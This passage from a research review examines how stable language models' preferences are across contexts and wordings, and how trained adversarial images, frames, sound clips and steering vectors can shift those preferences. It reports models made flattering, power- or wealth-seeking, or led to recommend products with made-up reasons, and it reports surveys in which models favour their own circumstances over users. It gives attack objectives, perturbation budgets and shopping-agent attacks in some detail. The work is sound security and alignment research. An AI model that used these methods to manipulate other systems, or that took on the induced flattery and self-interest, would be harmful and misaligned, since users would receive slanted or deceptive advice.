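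The survey's best-known findings are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, although the same model may deny this preference when asked outright. They inferred the rate from the model's estimated utilities for different numbers of lives in each country, rather than by asking about that trade directly. To these utilities they fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for the country.

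Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility become large differences in the number of lives. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (gap in b)/a. With a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 0.8 gives five to one. A shift of 0.35 in utility, less than the distance between the two lakes above, would halve the rate. This means a model's exchange rates can be unstable even when its ranking is quite stable.

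### The same choice inside a real task

Trhlik and colleagues tested how much the surrounding task matters by giving five models the same choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a bare question with no task. The task was stated at the top of the prompt, and an instruction to reason within it followed the options. The model could use up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing. Both experiments showed the same broad patterns when models could give only a one-letter answer, so the reasoning doesn't explain the results.

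In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published figures. Each model made 126,000 choices. In the second experiment, each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes covering human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model's own fate. Across both experiments, the five models made over 1.2 million choices.

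For the countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for each model and question. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 (37%) showed a statistically significant shift at the 5% threshold, while chance alone would produce about 15. They also ran controls on the larger of their two Llama models. Paraphrasing produced significant shifts in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about what chance would give. Changing the context produced significant shifts in 22 of 60.

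Answers shifted in 40% of comparisons on questions of taste and in 31% on questions with published answers, even though a fact such as life expectancy in Japan does not depend on who is writing about it. The practical effect differed more than these percentages suggest. Across contexts, the gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and the rest moved by 1.9 places on questions of taste and by only 0.4 on factual ones.

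All five models leaned more towards the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when answering the bare question. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues used bare questions and concluded that favouritism towards the Global North was built into the technology. But on questions of taste, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South overall. An auditor who asks only the bare question would see each model near the Global North end of its range.

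The utilities show a similar mixture of stability and change. Across all 50 outcomes, rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. Yet 60.8% of outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These findings are compatible because small changes in rank barely lower the correlation, which would still be about 0.98 if 48 of the 50 outcomes each moved by three places.

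The ranks of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, moving by 1.4 places on average between two contexts. Animals moved by 3.1 places, human lives by 2.9 and the model's own fate by 2.7. So the ranking moved least where one outcome was plainly worse than another, and most on the trade-offs that safety researchers had wanted to measure. The choice between two decent lakes is probably more like those trade-offs.

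Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved most and the smallest Llama least:

| Model | Country comparisons that shifted, out of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank | Exchange-rate variation, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

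Claude, the more capable model, does seem to adapt its choices more to the task. Real shifts would also be easier to detect if Claude's answers were just less noisy than the small Llama's. But noise should increase the variation in the last column, and the small Llama has the lowest figure there too. With only five models, this is tentative evidence against the expectation that better models are steadier by default.

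To calculate the last column, Trhlik and colleagues fixed the utility of "no change" at zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another to get an exchange rate. Suppose averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1 when the model writes a news article. The exchange rate is 2. If the utilities are 2.4 and 0.6 when it writes a Reddit post, the exchange rate doubles to 4. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the models, was 2.47. For human lives against money, it was 1.89.

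Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates exaggerates the typical change, and random error adds to the exaggeration. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, about 1.55-fold. Some pairs varied more than 30-fold, but I put little weight on those extremes because a ratio can become very large when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, as receiving one dollar might. These ratios undermine confidence in fixed exchange rates, but they measure something different from the famous rate, the number of American lives that equal one Japanese life.

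Some shifts affected morally serious choices. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other contexts for none.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes what a model favours or only its prediction of what readers expect. The answer affects what needs repair, but it matters less to someone asking where to swim, who is sent to a different lake either way. They treat the bare question as one of five contexts. It produced the most hedged reasoning, in a style close to a school essay, and only Reddit's rankings differed more from those of the other contexts.

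The effect looked smaller in free writing. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics, and software scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking on these traits changed with the context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points. However, the scores measure tone, and texts with the same tone can recommend different things.

### Who is asking

Developers run such surveys on their own models and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a survey in which models chose between a change to their own circumstances, such as being able to end a conversation, and a benefit to users, such as saving someone a few hours of work.

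Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and counted how often a model departed from its majority answer. Mythos Preview did so 8% of the time, and every model stayed below 24%. The preferences look fairly steady on this evidence.

Changing who seemed to be asking had a much larger effect. When asked the plain question, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the change to its own circumstances over a small benefit to a user 47% of the time. This rose to 80% when the prompt opened by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose less, from 40% to 45% and 57% respectively, while Mythos Preview's rose from 59% to above 80% with either addition. The order of the models stayed the same, so the survey is more trustworthy for comparing models than for estimating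 how often any of them would make this choice.

One could defend part of the shift, since a welfare team might actually carry out the change. The note about training is closer to a leading question. Either way, a tester who varied only the wording would have missed a 33-to-43-point shift in Opus 4.6.

In the same card, Anthropic ranks 3,600 tasks by letting Mythos Preview choose between pairs and carry out the one it preferred. Most reworded versions of the question gave rankings that correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. Anthropic calls this relatively robust, although at 0.73 one ranking accounts for only about half the variation in the other. Asking which task was most helpful gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking of tasks the model preferred. What an assistant prefers evidently differs from what it thinks would help most, so a user who asks "which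 would you choose?" may get one when they wanted the other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 chose a change to its own circumstances over helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 14% to 41% for the other models tested. This average includes both large and small benefits to users, so it does not show a fall from the April figures. In 71% of the responses that chose such a change, the model argued that the change would benefit users. Excluding those responses reduces the rate to 13%. Researchers can therefore misread what a model is favouring even when its choices are perfectly repeatable.

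Anthropic also had one group of automated interviewers steer Mythos 5.1 towards positive answers about its situation and another steer it towards negative ones. The model's ratings differed between the two groups by an average of 0.69 points on a seven-point scale. A judge model scored the consistency of its positions across interviews at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. The shift is modest, and Anthropic considers the model robust to such steering. But the interviewers' slant affected the ratings more than the choice of model did, since the average ratings of Mythos 5.1 and three other recent Claude models lie within 0.28 points of one another.

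Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the successors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

### What a model says and what it picks

A user who asks an assistant what it looks for in a lake gets a general principle, while a user who asks for a booking gets a choice. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured the gap between the two. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases, and paired them with specific scenarios. For each pair they compared the probability of endorsing a principle in general with the probability of following it in the scenarios:

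D = |P(principle, in the scenarios) − P(principle, when asked in general)|

The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both about seven times the example tolerance of 0.05 from the previous section. Gu and colleagues could not calculate a meaningful figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it declined to take sides on about 84% of the general questions. It did take sides in the scenarios, so users could learn its preferences only by watching what it chose.

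Some of the gap comes from scenarios where a different answer is reasonable. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but refused to let the car swerve into two. This refusal counts as a deviation, even though the general question was only about sacrificing one person.

A dating scenario is more informative. When GPT-4.1 was told it was Peter, it chose the better-looking of two partners over the one with the higher income. When it was told it was Kate, with the same looks and salary as Peter, it chose the partner with the higher income. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and stability but not gender, the only thing that had changed. An assistant that recommends Lake A may likewise give a sensible reason that had no influence on its recommendation.

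Eleos AI Research, an outside group, found a similar gap when it tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic's April card. The model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted what it chose. It tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks but did not pick them over concrete and simple ones. In Anthropic's own ranking, which also relied on choices, the model favoured difficult tasks. Eleos tested two unfinished versions of the model, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the disagreement also suggests that the model's choices depend on how a researcher sets them up.

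Instructions can completely hide a preference. Eleos found that the model wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when told to, but declined many of the same tasks when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done.

### When the position of an option decides

Some order effects appear only under certain conditions. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time.

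When the larger of two sums would arrive too late to meet a deadline, leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the smaller sum 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases. It mostly chose by the options' position rather than guessing, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, it kept its preference when the options swapped places, so a tester who checked for order effects only in that simpler question would have missed the problem.

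A model can also score high by following a fragile rule. The smaller Claude models reached the top range by using an all-or-nothing shortcut that failed when the deadline was further away.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire that asks respondents to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient, so asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably reveal its settled view.

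### Ordinary variation as a baseline

To measure the effect of an attack, researchers need to know how much an assistant's choices vary without one. Suppose an assistant recommends Lake A 80% of the time in a chat, 76% after the question is reworded and 60% when writing a Reddit post. If an altered photograph lowers the chat figure to 70%, its effect is larger than that of the rewording but smaller than that of the change of task. A drop to 5% couldn't plausibly be explained by ordinary variation. An experiment that changes the photograph and the task together can't separate their effects.

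A model's baseline choices may differ between pictures and text. A written option such as "a quiet lake with clear water" specifies which features to consider. With a photograph, the model has to pick out the features itself, and the image also includes light, weather and a camera angle. To compare the two fairly, a tester could have the model describe each photograph, then offer it the same choice once with the photographs and once with its own descriptions. If the model's choice changed, the tester would still have to check whether the descriptions had left something out.

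None of these surveys measures the worst case, because nobody was looking for it. Even 1.2 million decisions help little in finding it when they cover five contexts that researchers chose because they were common.

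## Experiments on open models: images and sounds trained to change what a model favours

Lan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable answer to each question about a photograph of a city at night. The model chose the unfavourable answer 18.5% of the time with the original photograph and 74.1% of the time after the researchers made faint changes to it. This shift of 56 percentage points, with no change in wording, is larger than the 43 points by which a leading note moved Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's survey.

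### Training the picture instead of the model

The attacker in this experiment has the model's parameters and can alter an image that a user will later find on a website, but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker wants the model's answer to lean a chosen way while still fitting the question and the original picture, and wants the altered picture to look unchanged.

Lan and colleagues first collected examples of the opinion they wanted, using 210 training questions about the city photograph, each with two full answers. For a question about what the image shows about city life, the target answer called the city hectic and impersonal, and the opposite answer called it vibrant. An unaligned model (one without the usual training to be polite and safe) wrote the answers, so LLaVA's tendency to avoid harsh answers did not limit them.

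They then adapted a method for training models. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts a model to fit human comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, each relative to a frozen copy of the model. Lan and colleagues leave the model alone and adjust the picture, using the clean picture as the reference point. If x is the clean picture, h the change and q the question, the rise for any answer is:

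rise(answer) = log P(answer | x + h, q) − log P(answer | x, q)

The computer then looks for a change that reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × rise(target) − β × rise(opposite) )

Here σ is the function that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability, and β is a constant that scales the two rises.

Suppose that, with the clean picture, the log-probability is −40 for the target (unfavourable) answer and −30 for the opposite (favourable) one. The favourable answer is then e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. Before any change, both rises are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose the altered picture moves the target answer to −33 and the opposite answer to −35. The rises are +7 and −5. With β = 0.1, the sum inside σ is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, σ(1.2) is about 0.77, and the loss falls to 0.26. The unfavourable answer is now about seven times as likely as the favourable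 one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rises, so it would also be 0.26 if the target answer fell to −42 and the opposite answer to −44. Both answers would then be less likely than before, and the model would probably say something else. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the reply the attacker wants. The only way to find out is to ask it new questions.

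Lan and colleagues reduced the loss using projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They ran 10,000 rounds, and one graphics card was enough for each model.

### How far the answers moved

The experiments used three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker wanted negative verdicts on the photographs of a city, a pizza and a person. Three other pictures each combined two contrasting scenes, and the attacker wanted the model to favour technology over nature, war over peace, or power over humility. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the attacker's answer. For LLaVA and Llama, it also gives the result when the picture was unaltered and a system prompt (a written instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to take the attacker's side.

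| Picture | LLaVA, clean → altered | LLaVA, system prompt | Llama, clean → altered | Llama, system prompt | Qwen, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 18.5 → 74.1 | 31.5 | 1.9 → 100 | 50.0 | 3.7 → 66.7 |
| Pizza | 11.8 → 50.0 | 41.5 | 5.9 → 88.2 | 82.4 | 11.8 → 79.4 |
| Person | 0 → 60.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 → 50.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 → 100 |
| Technology or nature | 38.6 → 77.3 | 59.1 | 27.3 → 90.9 | 63.6 | 13.6 → 43.2 |
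| War or peace | 27.3 → 67.3 | 38.2 | 14.6 → 78.2 | 72.7 | 5.5 → 40.0 |
| Power or humility | 42.2 → 64.4 | 57.8 | 37.8 → 75.6 | 64.4 | 48.9 → 84.4 |

The altered picture moved every model's choices in the intended direction every time, though Qwen still chose nature and peace more than half the time. It also worked better than Bailey and colleagues' earlier hijacking method for all six pictures on both models where Lan and colleagues compared the two methods. The widest gap was for the city picture on Llama, where the earlier method reached only 5.6%.

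The system prompt was more effective than the altered picture in only one case, when Llama judged the photograph of a person (83.3% against 50.0%). An attacker can't normally write the user's system prompt, so this isn't a better method of attack, but it shows that Llama's preferences could be shifted further than the picture shifted them.

Lan and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the models' written replies from 1 for favourable to 5 for harsh and detailed. With the system prompt, Llama's written replies about the person averaged 1.86, between favourable and neutral, although it picked the harsh answer from the menu five times out of six. With the altered picture they averaged 3.13, which is mildly critical. The system prompt had more effect than the picture on what Llama picked, but less effect on what it wrote. A multiple-choice test would therefore understate how much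 an altered picture can change a written review, such as one of a lake, that someone reads.

### A model that says it has no goals, until it sees the image

In another set of tests, the models answered questions unrelated to any picture: 200 about wealth, 200 about power and 200 that encouraged them to make things up. With an optimised image, wealth-seeking answers rose from 46% to 89% on LLaVA and from 50% to 92.5% on Llama. Power-seeking answers rose from 56% to 97.5% on LLaVA and from 43.5% to 89% on Llama. Made-up answers rose from 38.5% to 70.5% on LLaVA and from 48.5% to 80.5% on Llama. System prompts also raised all these figures, but by less.

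One question was whether having and accumulating money were important goals for the model. LLaVA normally replied that a language model has no personal goals, and it gave much the same answer with an image made by the earlier hijacking method. With the image from Lan and colleagues, it replied that having a good amount of money "is important to me", and mentioned buying a home and supporting loved ones. Since a chatbot has no use for a home, the model seems to be playing a different character, as with the gold bars.

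These tests also show that the image did more than make the model misread a scene, since misreading a photograph would give it no reason to say yes when asked whether wealth would be rewarding. However, the two other replies published for comparison, the normal one and the one with a system prompt, came from conversations with no image. The earlier method's image left the disclaimer in place, which is some evidence that not just any strange picture would remove it, but an image of random noise would have been a better control.

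### How much weight the numbers can bear

The test sets for the pictures in the table contain only about 30 to 55 questions each, but the large shifts are much larger than chance would likely produce. For the city on LLaVA, the percentages correspond to a rise from 10 to 40 answers out of 54, and chance might plausibly move the second figure by about 12 percentage points either way. Comparisons between methods are less reliable. On LLaVA's pizza questions, the new method beat the old one by 50.0% to 44.1%, a difference of two answers (17 against 15).

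A bigger weakness is that the experiment used only one picture for each opinion. The 54 city questions measure how well the effect carries over to new questions about that photograph, but they don't show whether a model's opinion of another city would be as easy to change. An attacker who can choose among many photographs doesn't need the method to work on all of them, so the weakness matters more for estimating the average risk than for deciding whether the attack is possible.

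GPT-4o's grades mix opinion with detail. A reply that criticises the landscape sharply but briefly gets a 4, and the same criticism with more detail gets a 5. An attack that produces longer replies can therefore seem more effective at changing preferences. The grader also saw a sample of the attacker's desired answer for each question. That sample came from the same kind of source as the training answers, so the grader may have favoured replies written in that style.

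Neither measure shows whether the replies stayed relevant, which was the attacker's second goal. Lan and colleagues give examples as evidence that they did. For the third goal, they rely on the pixel budget and report no test with human viewers. The attack also needed a fairly large budget. On LLaVA, the city picture's average grade was 1.02 at 1/255, 1.85 at 4/255, 2.22 at 8/255 and 4.00 at 16/255, so the typical reply was still close to neutral at 8/255. Bailey and colleagues needed only 4/255 to make a model produce a fixed sentence. The experiments differ in other ways, but it seems harder to give a model a flexible opinion than to make it recite something.

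All of this assumes white-box access to models that are small by current standards. Compression and added noise weaken the effect as well.

### Borders and patches that work on new pictures

Lan and colleagues trained patterns to work on any photograph of a landscape, food or people, so that an attacker with thousands of photographs would not have to optimise each one. They used a square patch or a border instead of invisible noise, because adding noise to a new picture can push some pixel values below 0 or above 255, and cutting them back to the allowed range damages the pattern. They trained each patch or border on 50 or 60 photographs and tested it on the same number of new ones.

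With the border, LLaVA's unfavourable choices rose from 28.3% to 53.3% for landscapes, from 34% to 58% for food and from 18% to 58% for people. Llama's reached 100%, 100% and 72% respectively. The patch had a somewhat weaker effect, and on LLaVA a system prompt produced more unfavourable choices than the patch did for landscapes and people. On Llama, the system prompt produced more unfavourable choices for people (96%) than either pattern, but the written replies again stayed favourable, with an average grade of 1.48. LLaVA showed the reverse with the patch, choosing the unfavourable answer less than half the time while its written replies received average grades between 3.4 and 4.3.

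These patterns were easy to see, since the main border took up 44% of LLaVA's input and the patch a quarter of it. Smaller patterns also worked. A patch covering about 3% of the picture produced an average grade of 3.90 for landscapes, and 36 tiny squares scattered over about 6% of it produced 3.62. A border worked until it became thinner than one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. Anyone who supplies many travel pictures, such as a booking site, could add such a pattern to all of them without knowing which lake a user would ask about.

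### Does the model still see the same picture?

Some replies in Lan and colleagues' examples appear to show a change in valuation as well as perception. Asked what a man's hairstyle suggested about his confidence, LLaVA first described a messy, relaxed look that showed he wasn't afraid to take risks. With the altered picture, it described "unkempt and disheveled" hair that suggested he neglected himself. LLaVA described the hair as messy both times but drew opposite conclusions from it, as we would expect if its valuation had changed.

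Other replies got the picture wrong or added to it. With a patch in the corner of the image, LLaVA called one view a "monotonous, ugly looking grassland or barren urban landscape", two descriptions that are unlikely to both be right. With a border, it complained that a skyline had buildings but no sky, and said that some fries came from a restaurant that nobody had mentioned. As with the "meaty stew" on the pizza, the model may have misperceived the image or invented details. The grades don't show which, because an invented fault also counts as criticism.

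Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, had already made this distinction by counting a reply as a success only if it both served the attacker's aim and was an appropriate answer about what the picture showed. They trained images to make older open models, including LLaVA, reply with a chosen sentiment, political slant, language or level of formality. LLaVA gave an optimistic reading of a stock chart with one trained image and a pessimistic reading with another. They then used several similarity measures and a separate language model to check that the replies still reflected the picture's content, which is better evidence on relevance than a set of examples.

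Zhang and colleagues' images also got LLaVA to answer in Spanish or French, although it ignored the same request in words. They suspect that the image brought out an ability of the underlying language model that later training had hidden. If so, some of these images affect the model in ways that a written instruction can't, and the objection by Lan and colleagues that hidden instructions work only as well as the model follows instructions doesn't apply to them.

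### Steering vectors

All the attacks so far work backwards from a desired reply. Another approach starts from the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can average these lists over flattering replies and over plain ones, and subtract:

v = average(flattering replies) − average(plain replies)

The result is called a steering vector. Suppose three of the numbers average 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 in flattering replies and 1.2, 0.5 and 1.4 in plain ones. That part of the vector is then 0.8, 0 and −0.4. If researchers add 1.5 times the vector while the model writes, these numbers change by 1.2, 0 and −0.6, and the model becomes more flattering. Subtracting the vector makes the model less flattering.

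Adding the vector directly requires control of the running model, which an outsider doesn't have. *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025) instead trained images to produce the same internal change. It tested them on LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 by giving each model a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to compare. Images trained to increase sycophancy barely raised the sycophantic answer's share of the probability, from 69.1% to 69.8% on LLaVA and from 75.5% to 75.6% on Idefics2. Images trained in the other direction reduced it to about 39% on both. Adding the vectors directly was similarly lopsided, so the images closely reproduced the vectors' effects, including their weakness at increasing sycophancy. The models' scores on 14,000 unrelated exam questions changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

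In these tests the trained image replaced the user's photograph, so they don't show how it would affect the answer to a question about a lake. A follow-up, *VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025), used a single image to steer both models, but the image had only weak effects on models it wasn't trained for.

### A picture frame that makes the model flatter

In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) kept the user's photograph and put a trained picture frame around it. On Qwen2.5-VL, the frame is 28 pixels wide on a 448 by 448 pixel canvas, so it covers 23% of the area and supplies the outer 60 of the 256 image tokens. Training starts from an ordinary-looking frame and can change each pixel value by at most 32/255. For models that process sound, they trained a short clip to play before the user's speech, starting from an everyday noise such as a chime or rain on a roof.

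To get a steering vector for a trait, the researchers had the model answer 20 questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and others that suppressed it. They kept the pairs of replies that differed as intended, then subtracted the model's average internal activity for the suppressed replies from its average for the encouraged ones. They recorded the internal activity that steering directly with this vector would cause, and trained the frame to reproduce it on 128 varied photographs.

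The training penalises too little movement along the steering vector and, separately, too much disturbance in every other direction. In tests on a different behaviour, a plain measure of overall distance failed because the steering vector is one direction among thousands and got almost no weight. Without the penalty on other directions, the model's replies became incoherent and eventually empty.

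A frame trained this way also works on photographs and questions that were not in its training data. With such a frame, when a user showed Qwen2.5-VL a dollhouse and asked whether it was a masterpiece, the model called the user "darling" and declared every detail perfect. To measure the effect, Bissenali and colleagues used 180 social prompts that invite excessive praise and compared each frame with direct steering. If a model scores 20 without steering and 50 with direct steering, a frame that raises the score to 40 recovers two thirds of the gain. On average over three vision models, the sycophancy frames recovered 67% of the gain.

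That figure is based on GPT-4.1 mini's scores, and it depends heavily on the judge. When other models scored the same replies, the frames recovered only 41% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 47% (GPT-6 Luna) of the effect of direct steering. The frames increased flattery under all three judges, but only GPT-4.1 mini's scores put the increase at more than half of what direct steering produces. GPT-4.1 mini had also selected the replies used to build the steering vectors, which is a reason to give the other two judges more weight.

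The scores for an "evil" persona have a different problem. The frames and clips recovered 148% of the gain, so the copy apparently worked better than the original. Bissenali and colleagues attribute this mostly to the judge's fixed prompt, which has it score harmful attitudes in general rather than the persona they had trained. The other judges also gave more than 100%, but changing the judge doesn't correct the prompt. The vectors for different personas also overlap, so a frame trained for one trait may strengthen others.

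Two harmless styles, Shakespearean English and Gen Z slang, help to check the method because they are easy to recognise. At least for these styles, sound clips were less effective than frames. Frames recovered 87% of the gain for Shakespearean English and 132% for Gen Z slang, while the matching sound clips recovered 26% and 51%.

Fifteen volunteers also compared pictures side by side and said which looked more suspicious. They picked the trained frame over the same frame before training 60% of the time, but the margin of error includes an even split. Both pictures had a frame, so the study doesn't show whether a user would wonder why a holiday photograph has one.

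### What the frames add about valuation

A frame leaves the photograph unchanged except for making it slightly smaller, and the steering vector comes from differences in how the model answers rather than from what any picture shows. It would therefore be hard to explain the flattery as the model mistaking the dollhouse for a better one.

Bissenali and colleagues also tested whether the evil frame works by shifting the model's activity along the evil vector. On Qwen2.5-VL, the frame made 66.6% of replies misaligned, meaning hostile to people or their interests. When they left the frame in place but held activity along the evil vector at its normal level, the rate fell to 4.9%. Doing the same with an unrelated vector left it at 62.5%. The frame therefore worked almost entirely through the vector they had trained it to shift. This is the clearest evidence so far that an altered image can change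 a disposition inside the model, not just what it sees.

A disposition is not quite a preference between options, since a model that effusively praises every photograph might praise both lakes and recommend the same one as before. Bissenali and colleagues didn't test choices between options, or ask the flattering model for a neutral description of the photograph to confirm that it still identified the same things. Lan and colleagues tested choices but not the mechanism. Together, the two experiments make it likely that an image can make a model value the same lake differently, but neither experiment shows this on its own.

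### Whether the effect lasts over a conversation

Lan and colleagues tested only single questions, which they name as a limitation. A user who asks about a lake will probably ask more questions, and the picture normally stays in the conversation, so it can influence every later reply. The model's own replies stay too, so a bad review in the first reply could affect an itinerary in the fifth even if the user had deleted the picture.

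Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested whether a picture can have an effect much later, with nothing in the earlier replies to help it. They trained each picture, within a budget of 8/255, to get two responses from the model. It should answer the first question normally, for instance by naming the landmark in the photograph. When the user later asks which stock, phone, car or party to choose, it should give the attacker's recommendation. The quantity they maximised adds the two together:

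log P(normal answer | first question, picture) + log P(attacker's answer | conversation so far, later question, picture)

During training, the conversations varied in length, up to eight turns. The tests used conversations of up to 27 turns on three open models with about 8 billion parameters each. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the recommendation when asked and had not mentioned it earlier.

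The attack succeeded at least some of the time for every model and every recommendation. It still worked after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, in conversations of over 10,000 tokens, and when those exchanges were all about planning a holiday. Rewording the question lowered the success rate slightly. The attack generally worked less often on Qwen3-VL than on the older Qwen2.5-VL. Even a modest success rate would be enough for an attacker who tests pictures before publishing them.

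A simpler attack, trained only on the final answer, failed almost completely after the first turn. The opinions that Lan and colleagues' pictures induce may not last either, since the pictures weren't trained on longer conversations.

The delayed recommendations look more like memorised responses to a trigger than changed preferences. One of the cars the models recommended, the "Apple iCar", doesn't exist, so a change in how they value cars could not have produced it. The models often made up reasons for their recommendations. One told the user to buy GameStop shares and added that it had bought some itself earlier that day. The attack therefore doesn't show that a changed valuation lasts for 25 turns, though this may not matter much to the user, because the advice is equally bad either way.

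The earlier replies weren't always as normal as the test required, either. Schlarmann and Hein searched them only for words connected with the recommendation. In one successful conversation, a user asked how to organise an email inbox, and the model said this wasn't possible "using this picture" before giving sensible advice. Four people judged 95.2% of a sample of the unrelated replies helpful, so such oddities were probably uncommon, but an attentive user might have noticed this one.

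*Attention Hijacking* suggests why effects fade when the questions change, though it covers separate questions rather than conversations, and fixed replies rather than opinions. On InternVL-2.5, another open model, a standard attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with the question used in training, 34.1% with similar questions and 3.5% with unrelated ones. In the successful cases, the model gave more weight to the image tokens than to the words of the question while writing the reply. When the attack also trained the picture to keep that weight high, it succeeded 95.7% of the time even on unrelated questions. A long conversation adds thousands of text tokens that compete with the picture for weight, so a lasting attack probably has to keep the weight on the image high in a similar way.

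There is little evidence on whether trained dispositions persist. In the published examples from Bissenali and colleagues, the model that praised the dollhouse sounded just as delighted when the user mentioned making tiny curtains next. But that exchange covers only two turns, and in the second the model could have been imitating its own gushing first reply.

Some of these effects persist when the model is changed. Schlarmann and Hein trained pictures on Qwen3-VL that worked about as well on two versions other developers had trained further, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. Bissenali and colleagues trained a frame on Qwen2.5-VL to make it give wrong answers that showed no sign of a problem, and the same frame lowered the accuracy of the model's coding and mathematics versions by 21 to 39 percentage points. A company that builds a private travel assistant on a public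 model therefore can't assume that keeping its parameters secret will protect the assistant.

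## Choice experiments with shopping and recommendation agents

The trained picture frame made a model praise a dollhouse effusively, but the experiment didn't show whether the model would then buy that dollhouse rather than another. Experiments with shopping agents can test such choices. A shopping agent is an assistant that operates a browser for the user, using screenshots to see the page and clicking and typing until it has bought or booked something. Researchers change one of the options and count how often the agent picks it.

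These experiments measure revealed preference, which needs its own tests because a model's choices can depart from the principles it endorses, as GPT-4.1's did. Choices are also easier to score than opinions. Estimates of how much the frames increased flattery depended on which model judged the replies, but no judge is needed to tell whether an agent put a shirt in the basket. A user who lets an agent make a purchase may also see only the result, not the other options.

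### One altered picture among five

For *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a mock clothes shop that shows five products of one kind, such as five T-shirts. The user asks the agent to visit the shop, choose the best product and buy it. One seller has altered their product's photograph by at most 8/255. The seller knows the page layout, but not where the product will appear or which rivals will be beside it. The shop shows no prices, because an agent might otherwise choose the cheapest product.

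Many earlier attacks optimize an image so that the model gives one fixed reply. That is difficult here because the agent replies by clicking, and the right place to click depends on where the product appears. Seip and Hein's method, PRAC, instead changes how much the model draws on each part of the screen while it decides.

Components called attention heads control this. Whenever the model writes a token, each head divides its weight among all the earlier tokens, including the image tokens, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with more weight have more influence on what the head passes on. PRAC adjusts the seller's picture to increase this quantity:

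score = average of log( weight on the seller's picture / weight on the whole screenshot )

The average covers the attention heads and the words of the reply that draw most on the screenshot. Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the screenshot, including 0.03 on the seller's picture, which gives a ratio of 0.1. If the altered picture gets 0.12 and the total stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.4 and the weight on the rest of the page falls from 0.27 to 0.18. The picture has to work anywhere, so the computer averages the gradient over all five positions and regularly swaps in a new rival.

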